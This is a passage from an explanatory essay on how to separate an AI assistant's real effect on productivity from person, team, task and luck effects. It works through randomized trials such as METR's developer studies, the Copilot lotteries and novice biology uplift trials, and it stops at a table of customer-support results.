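# Separating an AI Assistant's Real Contribution from Team, Task and Luck Effects

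## What has to be separated, and what the AI is compared with

An AI assistant is a system, today usually a large language model, that helps a person do work such as drafting a memo, writing code, looking into a symptom or planning an experiment. Companies, governments and researchers want to know how much such a system adds. This is hard to measure because when people who work with an AI do well, the reason may be the AI, their own skill, their team, the tasks they happened to take on, or chance. Economists face the same problem when they estimate how much a manager adds to a firm, as do investors when they judge whether a fund manager's good record reflects skill or luck. Much of the method for judging AI comes from economics and finance, and from randomized trials in medicine.

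Suppose a company offers its staff an AI assistant, and some months later the staff who use it average 12 finished tasks a week and the rest average 8. Of the 4 extra tasks, suppose 2 are due to the users being more capable to begin with, 1 to their having easier tasks, 0.5 to luck (a stretch with few interruptions, say) and 0.5 to the AI. Without the AI, the users would have finished 11.5 tasks a week, so the true gain is a little over 4%, not the 50% the vendor would claim from comparing 12 with 8.

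The split is invented because the company's raw data could not reveal it. The data consist of two averages, 12 and 8. These averages would be the same if the AI had contributed all 4 extra tasks, or if it had slowed its users down by 1 task a week while ability, easy work and luck together added 5. More months of the same records would average out the luck but would not separate the effects of the AI, ability and easy work.

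### One person, one task, two outcomes

What the company lacks is the number 11.5: what the same people would have done, on the same tasks, without the AI. Statisticians build their definition of an effect on exactly this missing number. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, formalized the idea, building on work by Donald Rubin. Take a unit *u*, which here is one person doing one task at one time. The unit has two potential outcomes, Y_t(*u*) if the person has the AI and Y_c(*u*) if the person does not. The AI's contribution is the difference between them:

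Y_t(*u*) − Y_c(*u*)

If an analyst writes a report with the AI on Tuesday, nobody can observe how long the same report would have taken her that day without it. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and describes two ways around it. One is to measure under one condition, then under the other, and assume that nothing else changed in between. That is reasonable for laboratory equipment or a light switch, but much less so for an analyst, who will write the report faster the second time because she has already written it once.

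The other way gives up on the individual and estimates an average. The average of Y_t − Y_c over a population equals the average of Y_t minus the average of Y_c, and different people can supply the two averages. Some work with the AI, others work without it. Everything then depends on whether the two groups are alike in other respects. For the company they are not:

12 − 8 = (12 − 11.5) + (11.5 − 8)

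The first bracket is the AI's effect on the people who used it. The second, 3.5 tasks, is the gap that would have existed between the two groups without the AI. Luck accounts for 0.5 of that gap. The other 3 are a selection effect, a distortion caused by differences between the people or tasks observed with AI and those observed without it. Randomly assigning access removes selection effects on average, but most workplaces let people choose whether to use the AI.

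### A model of output

The same bookkeeping fits in one line:

log output = person effect + team effect + task effect + AI effect + match between person and AI + luck

The logarithm is there because these influences tend to multiply. An easy assignment that lifts everyone's output by a tenth gives a fast worker more extra tasks than a slow one. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and a small difference in logs reads directly as a percentage, so that 0.04 is about 4%. In these terms the invented company looks like this (with no difference in teams, and no difference in how well people and AI suit each other):

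| Source of the gap | Tasks a week | Multiplies output by | Adds to log output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler people | 2 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| Easier tasks | 1 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| Luck | 0.5 | 1.045 | 0.044 |
| The AI | 0.5 | 1.043 | 0.043 |
| Whole gap, from 8 to 12 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.405 |

The person effect is the lasting part of output that comes from the skill, experience, diligence and anything else a person carries from one job to the next. The team effect is the lasting part that comes from colleagues, the manager and the way the group works. It can make an ordinary engineer in a good team look better than a good engineer in a bad one. The task effect is high for easy tasks and low for hard ones. The AI effect is the average proportional change in output that comes with access to a given system, relative to a stated alternative. Luck is the part that would not recur if the same people did equivalent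 work again under the same conditions.

The remaining term is the match, which is how much more or less a person gets out of a given AI than the average person does. It sums to zero across people because anything common to all of them belongs to the AI effect. A person's match can change over time. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who run trials of AI access. One expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first, but perhaps a good deal from the same tool after six months of learning to use it.

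### Standard errors, confidence intervals and fixed effects

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. The experimenters randomly assigned people to develop a product idea alone or in a pair, with or without generative AI. Expert evaluators who did not know the conditions then scored the proposals. Individuals with AI scored 0.373 standard deviations higher than individuals without it. The standard deviation here measures how widely scores spread among people working alone without AI.

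The standard error of that estimate is 0.106, which is how far the estimate would typically move by chance if the experimenters repeated the trial with new participants. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, here from 0.17 to 0.58. Over many repetitions, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value.

Both notions deal only with chance. If the invented company had a million employees, luck would average out and the gap between users and non-users would settle at 3.5 tasks with a very narrow interval, but the AI would still be responsible for only 0.5 of those tasks.

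A fixed effect addresses some of what remains. It is a separate constant estimated for each person, team or firm, and it absorbs everything about them that does not change. Suppose Ana finishes 14 tasks in a week with AI and 13.5 in a week without, while Ben finishes 8.5 with and 8 without. Ana uses the AI in nine weeks out of ten and Ben in one out of ten. A comparison of all AI weeks with all other weeks gives 13.45 against 8.55, an apparent gain of 4.9 tasks, because nearly all the AI weeks are Ana's. With a fixed effect for each person, the analyst compares each person's AI weeks with that same person's other weeks, and the gain is 0.5 tasks.

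The method has two limitations. If Ana uses the AI mainly in weeks when her work is easy, her constant will not account for this, because the difficulty of her work changes from week to week. A colleague who used the AI every week adds no information about its effect, since there is no week without it to compare.

### Compared with what?

"The effect of a cause is always relative to another cause," Holland wrote, and the point has practical bite for AI. The practitioners who spoke to Paskov and colleagues described comparison groups of very different kinds: some had only basic internet search or non-AI tools, others had human experts or other software to turn to. The situation that AI-assisted work is compared with is its baseline, and each baseline answers a different question. (Some authors also use the word for a measurement of the same people before they get the AI. That is a different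 thing, and it is no substitute for a comparison group.)

The most obvious baseline is no AI. Comparing against it shows what difference access makes, but "no AI" is hard to define. One of the interviewees pointed out that programmers had autocomplete and other coding aids long before GitHub's Copilot, so a trial of Copilot against "nothing" actually compares it with earlier software, some of which was once called AI.

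Safety studies usually use web search as the baseline, because the aim is to measure what an AI adds to information anyone can already find. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices attempted difficult biology problems on a computer, with either several AI models or the internet only. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The interval is wide partly because the study had 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice work.

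A medical trial with a similar baseline found the opposite. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios. Those without an assigned AI could use any method they liked, and most searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with AI. The two trials differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to any one of them. The medical trial used older models, such as GPT-4o, and short scenarios, while the biology participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

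Search is also becoming a less clean baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in, which exposes the comparison group to some of what is being tested. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues told their internet-only group to use a plain results tab.

For an organization whose staff already have an AI, the useful baseline is an older model, because the decision is whether to upgrade. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models and found that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. If that rate held, someone upgrading from a two-year-old model would finish a task in about 15% less time.

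Comparing the pair with the AI working alone measures what the person adds, which is sometimes negative. In the medical trial, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Any claim of synergy, meaning performance that neither the person's ability nor the AI's accounts for, needs this comparison as well as one with the person working without AI.

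The last alternative is a human colleague in the AI's place. At Procter & Gamble, pairs without AI scored 0.245 standard deviations above people working alone. The AI therefore raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations compared with having no help, but only by about 0.13 compared with having a teammate. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.35 for the second figure, so we can't rule out that a colleague is just as good. However, a colleague also takes up a second person's working day, which the quality scores don't measure.

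If the benefits of a teammate and of AI added up, as the additive model assumes, pairs with AI in the same trial would have scored about 0.62. They scored 0.39. The shortfall of 0.23 has a standard error of about 0.17, so it may be due to chance, but it is a reason to treat "AI effect plus team effect" as an approximation.

Merali's experiment shows most plainly how one AI can earn very different credit. Expert graders marked the work on a seven-point scale, and *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, his summary of the results, gives averages for people alone, people with AI, and, on tasks that did not require the AI to use tools, the AI alone. Here is what they imply for a person working with one of the best models tested:

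| Baseline | Baseline score | Person with a top model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 3.5 | 4.3 | +0.8 |
| Person with an early model | 4.3 | 4.3 | about 0 |
| Top model alone | above 6 | 4.3 | worse than −1.7 |

A buyer can correctly be told both that AI improves the work by a good margin and that using the better model makes no difference. The third row shows the person's contribution, and the result is surprising because participants earned double for work graded 5 or higher and could often have earned that bonus by submitting the model's first draft. Merali does not settle on a cause.

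The choice of outcome matters as much as the baseline, because the newer models that added nothing to quality still saved time. The figures are also dated. The tasks took half an hour on average, participants used a plain text chat, and the newest model was GPT-5, so the results don't cover agents that carry out long jobs by themselves.

### The dispute over "uplift"

Researchers call what the AI contributes "uplift", but they disagree about what the word means. In AI safety it often refers to dangerous capability, where the worry is that a chatbot could help a novice do harm that used to require an expert. Productivity researchers use it for any gain in performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for trials of AI access, finds that leading organizations use the word in contradictory ways. RAND, the American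 research institute, counts any increase in human performance that comes from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute ties the word to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and gives no methodological definition. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means the improvement from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

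These uses are more alike than they sound. The first three all concern whether access to AI makes people more capable at something, and the safety version adds a concern about who those people are. The more serious complaint is that "uplift" implies a gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues that this biases how researchers design, analyse and report their studies. It recommends "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero. Paskov and colleagues concede that "human uplift study" is a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement, but they keep it because policy circles have settled on it. The complaint matters in practice, because people with AI did worse at naming conditions in the medical trial.

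Uplift is the change in a stated outcome, which can be negative, that results from giving people access to an AI system. A complete claim about uplift also includes the people, the task, the baseline and the period. For example, among Procter & Gamble professionals working alone on product ideas for a day, access to AI raised the quality of proposals by 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.17 to 0.58) compared with working alone without it.

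*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after trial runs with volunteers, that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies and that they should describe how AI changes what people do. The proposed standards, by contrast, would require stronger statistical evidence than is customary before anyone announces a new effect. The right approach depends on the use. Description may be enough for a safety team that wants to learn where novices get stuck, but a rule that triggers at a certain level of uplift needs an estimate and an interval.

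### Who relies on the answer

Such rules exist. The large AI companies have published frameworks that tie safeguards to capability thresholds, and laws in California and New York require public reporting of safety evaluations. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. They also note that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants.

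Many thresholds are defined by an increase in human capabilities but do not specify whether the human in the comparison already has AI. If the baseline is always last year's model, each release may add too little to cross the threshold, even if the total increase is large. One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

Economic forecasts depend on the same estimates. Merali uses a deliberately cautious method from the economist Daron Acemoglu, which multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by the average productivity boost on those tasks and by labour's share of costs (57%). Acemoglu's own inputs gave growth of about 0.5% over a decade. Merali lets the boost compound by 8% a year and gets about 20%. That result requires an average boost of roughly 176% on exposed tasks, but his participants with AI earned 81% more base pay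 per minute than those without. The forecast therefore assumes that the yearly improvement continues for a decade.

Predicting how fast AI will speed up AI research requires a similar figure for researchers. The predictions will be wrong if a rise in output comes partly from task substitution, in which people do different work because AI has made some tasks easier. Merali plans to repeat his experiment on machine-learning research projects that last several days.

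Purchasing decisions are a common example. Michelle Vaccaro, who studies how people and AI work together, said in an MIT Sloan article that organizations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. A manager at the invented company who compares only 12 with 8 will believe that each licence adds 4 tasks a week, when it actually adds half a task.

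## Randomly assigning access to AI

The manager who compared 12 tasks with 8 could have used a lottery to measure the AI's contribution. Suppose the company had randomly chosen half its staff to get the assistant and made the other half wait six months. Capable people, easy work, good teams and lucky weeks would have been spread across both halves. Any gap between the halves beyond what chance produces would have been due to the AI.

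In the additive model of output, the gap in average log output between the two groups is

AI effect + gap in person effects + gap in team effects + gap in task effects + gap in luck

With a lottery, the last four terms average zero over all possible draws, because nothing about a person influences which half they land in. This holds even for traits that nobody has thought to measure. In any one draw, the AI group may still happen to include more of the company's stars, but the standard error accounts for such chance gaps, which tend to shrink as the sample grows. When people volunteer to use AI, the gaps need not average zero, and a larger sample does not remove this selection effect.

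### What to draw lots for

Access to the AI can be randomly assigned by task, by person or by team. Suppose a trial has 200 people in 20 teams of ten, and each person does ten tasks. The standard deviation of log output is 0.15 between teams, 0.30 between people in the same team, and 0.60 between tasks done by the same person, including luck. The example ignores differences in how much each person gains from the AI. Every row below uses the same 2,000 tasks.

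| Lottery over | Cancels exactly | Balances only on average | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each person's tasks | Person and team effects | Task effects, luck | √(2 × 0.36/1,000) = 0.027 | about ±5% |
| Half of each team's people | Team effects | Person and task effects, luck | √(2 × 0.126/100) = 0.050 | about ±10% |
| Half of the teams | Nothing | Everything | √(2 × 0.0351/10) = 0.084 | about ±16% |

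Here 0.126 is the variance of one person's average over ten tasks (0.30² + 0.60²/10), and 0.0351 is the variance of a team's average over ten people (0.15² + 0.126/10). A true effect of 4% would be hard to detect in any of the three trials. An analyst can regain some precision by comparing how much each person's output changed from its earlier level.

Assigning AI access by task gives the most precise estimate because each person serves as their own comparison. It is also the hardest design for participants to follow, since they must repeatedly stop using the AI, and it measures only the effect on tasks that somebody has already chosen to do. If Ana learns a trick from the AI on Monday and uses it on an AI-free task on Tuesday, the measured gap shrinks. Assigning by person avoids this problem, but Ana can still teach the trick to Ben, who has no AI access. Assigning by team keeps most such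 spillovers among people with the same access, but makes the margin of error three times as wide.

### Sixteen developers who thought they were faster

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests AI systems, randomly assigned access to AI by task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes its first trial. Sixteen software developers listed bugs to fix and features to add in large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks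 of about two hours each.

Defining the tasks before randomly assigning access to AI prevents the AI from inflating measured output. Earlier workplace experiments counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, and AI can increase both without raising productivity, by making code wordier or by leading people to split one job into three.

The analysis is a regression with one line per task:

log *T* = α + β·AI + δ·log *F* + error

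*T* is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI. The forecast is a proxy for the task effect, and the coin flip cannot have influenced it because developers made it beforehand. On average, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by the developers' forecasts, those tasks also happened by chance to be slightly harder. After adjusting for the forecasts, β corresponds to tasks taking 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

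The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they believed they had needed 80 minutes with it, when they had needed 119. Outside experts were even further off: 34 in economics and 54 in machine learning predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody can observe on a single task.

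Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: over-optimism about AI, which kept developers using it; their familiarity with the projects; the size and age of the code; unreliable AI output; and background knowledge that only the developers had. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. On tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They may have wanted more than speed, since 69% kept using Cursor after the trial and some said the work felt easier.

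The reported times look sound, since on tasks with usable screen recordings, the recordings gave a slowdown of 25% and the developers' own reports gave 24%. But the sample of 16 developers is small. The interval for the slowdown starts at only 2%, and it widens somewhat when the analysis treats the developers as a random draw from a larger population. Subgroup results are little better than anecdote. The evidence that practice with Cursor helps came from one developer, the only one with more than 50 hours of experience, who sped up by about 25%. After publication, a second developer reported having misstated their hours and belonging in that group too, which reduced the group's speedup to about zero.

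### The second trial, and why METR distrusts it

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025. By then, many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out coding tasks largely by themselves. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
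| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero. But the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell 31%, from 1.19 in the first trial to 0.82 in the returning group. If the two estimates are independent, their intervals imply a drop of roughly 5% to 50%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, only ten of the original sixteen developers returned, on different terms, and METR regards its data as very weak evidence for the size of the change.

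A growing share of developers declined to join METR's trial because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. Developers who joined had to submit tasks, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held some back because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would otherwise take 20.

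All of this happened before random assignment, so the comparison was still fair for the tasks that remained. But the remaining tasks and people were disproportionately those that developers expected AI to help least.

A more damaging problem arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the longest no-AI tasks go unfinished, the remaining ones take less time on average, which makes the AI look worse than it is. In the first trial, by contrast, developers failed to get to seven no-AI tasks and six AI tasks, and those who finished all their tasks showed a similar slowdown of 21%.

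Finally, task time stopped being a reliable measure. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, does something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and takes 10 minutes to check the result. The task has taken 60 minutes or 20, depending on whether the wait counts. If the same task takes 50 minutes by hand, AI has either lengthened it by 20% or shortened it by 60%. Developers who ran agents in parallel found it hard to say how long anything had taken. Some also reported task substitution, choosing work that suited the agents, and others said the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions.

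METR concludes that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. This assumes that developers hold back the tasks on which AI would actually save the most time. The first trial, in early 2025, gives reason to doubt that assumption, because developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to look for differences in AI's effect across tasks and developers. AI reduced the time taken by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Developers' expectations therefore seem somewhat informative, but the gap is small, TFD gives no uncertainty interval for it, and the one-hour cutoff was chosen with the aim of making it large. The effect varied more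 between developers than between tasks. In a model with a separate AI effect for each developer, the largest estimated speedup was 25%.

TFD then estimated how much the missing work might add to the speedup, assuming that half of all the work was missing and that this half resembled the most favourable cases in the data. It averaged four numbers: the overall speedup, that speedup plus the 7-point gap between the two sorts of task, the fastest developer's speedup, and that developer's speedup plus 7 points. The result is about 20%, which TFD presents as a deliberately high scenario, not a best guess.

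### Putting bounds on the missing tasks

A scenario gives one number. Bounds show everything that is possible between two stated extremes. If *m* is the share of tasks that developers withheld, then for tasks of similar length

overall effect = (1 − *m*) × effect on submitted tasks + *m* × effect on withheld tasks

METR's survey counted the developers who withheld tasks but not the number of tasks they withheld, so *m* is unknown. For the new developers, the effect on time for submitted tasks was −4%. Suppose the effect on withheld tasks was somewhere between a 19% increase in time, as in the first trial, and a 90% decrease, as for the developer who described taking 2 hours with AI instead of 20.

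| Share of tasks withheld | Overall effect if AI adds 19% on them | Overall effect if AI saves 90% on them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2% | −13% |
| 25% | +2% | −26% |
| 50% | +8% | −47% |

Sampling error adds further uncertainty. A thousand more submitted tasks would reduce it but would not narrow the bounds, because their width depends only on *m* and the extremes. Spending money on reducing *m* is therefore worthwhile. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with better pay, and tasks set by the experimenters. It could also assign AI by developer rather than by task, so that nobody has a reason to hold back a particular task. However, people who dislike working without AI would then have even more reason to refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise.

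Bounds can be narrow when little data is missing. In the first trial, 27 tasks had not been through code review when the trial ended, so the time needed for final corrections was unknown. Becker and colleagues assumed an hour of corrections for each of these tasks in one condition and none in the other, then reversed the assumption. The observed averages were only 9 and 15 minutes. The estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

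The first trial tested AI tools from early 2025, and the second tested tools from late 2025. Based on conversations with participants, METR judged it likely that by early 2026 developers were getting more speed from AI than in its first trial. Models have kept improving since then, so neither trial measures the effect of today's tools.

### Three companies and one coding assistant

The largest randomized evidence on programmers is even older. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed lotteries that three companies held in 2022 and 2023 when deciding whether to adopt GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as developers typed. They counted pull requests, the finished pieces of code that developers submit for colleagues to review.

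| Company | Developers | Lottery over | Head start with Copilot | Change in pull requests (standard error) | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | People and teams | 8 months | +27.4% (12.9) | 64% |
| Accenture | 320 | People | 5 months | +17.9% (18.7) | 30% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,054 | Teams | up to 6 weeks | +54.0% (42.6) | 6% |

Across the 4,867 developers left after exclusions, access to the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by an estimated 26.1%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. This combined estimate weights each company by the inverse of its squared standard error. The manufacturer had the most developers but gets the least weight, because it randomly assigned access by team and the last teams waited only six weeks. Most of the exclusions are not a concern, since the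 people Cui and colleagues removed at Microsoft mainly turned out not to be software developers. The exclusion of a second experiment at Accenture is more of a concern, because including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%. Accenture abandoned that experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants.

Data from the same companies also indicate how inaccurate estimates can be without a lottery. Comparing how developers' output changed once they took up Copilot, regardless of who had won access, gives a gain of 7.6% at Microsoft and 52.7% at Accenture, against 27.4% and 17.9% from the lotteries. Selection appears to have lowered the estimate at Microsoft and raised it at Accenture. Some of this may be chance, and the two methods average over somewhat different developers, but the results suggest that a standard discount would not reliably correct such comparisons.

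The 26% gain at these companies and the 19% slowdown in METR's study need not conflict. METR's developers were experts working on code they knew very well, while Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced staff. The two studies also used different tools and measured different outcomes. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which can vary in size, whereas METR used tasks fixed in advance. Cui and colleagues reply that the size of pull requests stays fairly stable within one company. Their quality checks gave mixed results. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, but at Accenture the share of compile attempts that succeeded fell by 17%.

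### Being offered AI and using it

The 26% is the effect of *using* Copilot. A company that buys it for everyone should expect less, because in all three experiments 30% to 40% of developers never tried it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered it signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails the following February brought the share to 42.5%.

Let *p*₁ be the share of people with the offer who use the AI, and *p*₀ the share without the offer who use it anyway. The offer can change the average only through people whose use depends on it, so

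effect of the offer = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × effect of use

At Microsoft *p*₀ was 0.5%. If using Copilot raises output by 27.4%, offering it raised average output by 0.08 × 27.4 = 2.2% at the take-up of the first two weeks and by 0.42 × 27.4 = 11.5% at the take-up after the reminders. The effect of the offer grew between September and March because more people had opened the tool, not because the tool had improved.

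The lottery assigns the offer, so researchers can measure the offer's effect directly (the "intention to treat" effect). They then divide it by *p*₁ − *p*₀, the difference in usage rates between the two groups, to get the effect of use (the "local average treatment effect"). This assumes that the offer changes output only by changing use, and that it discourages nobody from using the AI. The result applies only to people whom the offer persuaded to use the AI, and they may be unusual. Cui and colleagues suggest they could be junior developers who still read every email and who gain more than most, or less active developers, who gain less.

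Dividing by a small number also magnifies every error. At Microsoft, the offer effect on the share of reviewers who approved a piece of code was 3.8%, with a standard error of 1.2, while the use effect was 24.0%, with a standard error of 11.5. When Cui and colleagues gave more weight to the periods in which the two groups' use differed most, the estimated use effect dropped to 9.9%, with a standard error of 3.3.

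METR's 19% slowdown is also an offer effect. In the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, developers did not prompt AI in 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed, and they used it in 3 of 54 tasks where it was not. AI use therefore differed by about 78 percentage points between the two groups of tasks. Dividing the effect (in logs) by 0.78 raises the estimated slowdown from 19% to about 25%. This estimate is rough because the 16.4% ignores automatic code completion, which developers used nearly all the time.

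*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the offer effect as the main result and the use effect as a check. Cui and colleagues put the use effect first, arguing that adoption was rising so fast that the early offer effects would soon be out of date. Which effect matters more to a buyer depends partly on the contract. A company that pays for every seat needs the offer effect, while one that pays only for actual use may care more about the use effect.

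### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of what AI adds to novices' work in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. Random assignment gave 77 of them the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 the internet only. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had AI.

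The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with both a large harm and a large benefit. The researchers had planned for rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, and with so few successes the trial had little statistical power. In a model fitted afterwards, which pools all five tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's (0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The evidence leans towards a modest benefit, much smaller than the fourfold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found for biology problems on a computer.

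Participants' beliefs again changed with little relation to their results. As the weeks passed, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Twenty-five participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as failures. On the task where AI seemed to help most, this gives success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among regular attenders, the rates are 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The second comparison shows a larger difference, but it excludes people based on their attendance after random assignment, which AI access could have influenced. Losing similar numbers from each group, 13 with AI and 12 without, reduces this concern, but the kinds of people who left may still have differed.

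Bounds on the main outcome show how much the result depends on counting dropouts as failures. If every dropout with AI would have completed the sequence and no dropout without it would have, AI would have raised completion by 15 percentage points. In the reverse case, AI would have lowered it by 17 points. Both extremes are implausible because so few regular attenders succeeded, but this is a judgement, and the lottery alone does not rule them out.

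### Keeping the comparison intact

A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that patients who do not get the drug in a clinical trial usually cannot get it elsewhere, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. Microsoft ended its experiment early because developers in the comparison group kept asking for Copilot. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the laptops and the network, but 4 of the 76 internet-only participants still admitted to using it occasionally.

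Besides blocking, the practitioners suggested usage logs, separate rooms or schedules, and an amnesty at the end, when participants can confess to using AI without penalty and researchers can exclude those who did. But exclusion removes the comparison group's keenest AI users while their counterparts in the AI group stay in. It is safer to keep everyone and raise *p*₀ in the formula above to account for the confessions.

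People who have access may also barely use it, or use it badly. In the biology trial, use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of words), and heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check. Researchers can train both groups beforehand, as Hong and colleagues did with a four-hour course. The guidelines also recommend measuring skill with AI before the lottery and drawing lots separately among the more and less skilled. But training changes what the trial estimates. A trial with untrained users estimates what a model does for people now, while a safety team may need to know what it will do once they have had years of practice. One interviewee complained that studies often conflate the two.

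Participants know whether they have AI, so enthusiasm or disappointment may account for part of any effect. Researchers can still hide group assignments from the graders. Under the guidelines, both groups should also work in the same interface, with the AI features switched off for one group. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of a better screen layout for an effect of the AI.

Models also change during a trial. The participants with AI in the biology trial gained GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. Paskov and colleagues explain that if an update reaches the whole AI group at once, the comparison stays fair, but the trial then measures a changing product instead of a particular model. If the update reaches only some of the group, participants in the same condition receive different treatments. Companies can also alter a model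 without renaming it. One interviewee noticed that the same model had begun to refuse far more requests. The practitioners suggest that AI companies guarantee access to a fixed version throughout a study.

Readers can allow for these problems only if researchers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what a company should disclose under six headings: the threat, how the test works, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people performed, and how the company interpreted the results. It is designed for tests in which a model answers questions by itself, and gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people. Its criteria cover the quality of the reporting, not of the test. Several of its items still suit a trial well, such as the exact model version, the safeguards in force and the results that would have counted against the conclusion.

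*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes 33 recommendations for trials. Its template sentence for stating results has blanks for the people, task, baseline and period, and ends with a warning that any wider claim needs further evidence. Nobody has yet checked whether trials that follow the guidelines turn out better.

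## Finding the AI's effect in workplace usage records

Many organizations introduce an AI assistant before they try to measure what it adds, and by then randomly assigning access is no longer practical. Microsoft was in this position with GitHub Copilot. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill point out in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) that taking the tool away from a random group of engineers would disrupt their work and lead them to use other tools. It would also measure the effect of losing Copilot instead of the benefit of having it.

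Such a company does have records of who used the AI, when they used it, and how much work they finished before and after they started. The records can cover tens of thousands of people over many months, but those people or their managers decided who used the AI and when.

### Two comparisons that mislead

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents answering technical questions for a large software company. An AI that suggests replies during a chat reached some of them, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The raw averages were:

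| Agents | Issues resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 1.7 |
| Got the AI, before they had it | 2.0 |
| Got the AI, after they had it | 2.5 |

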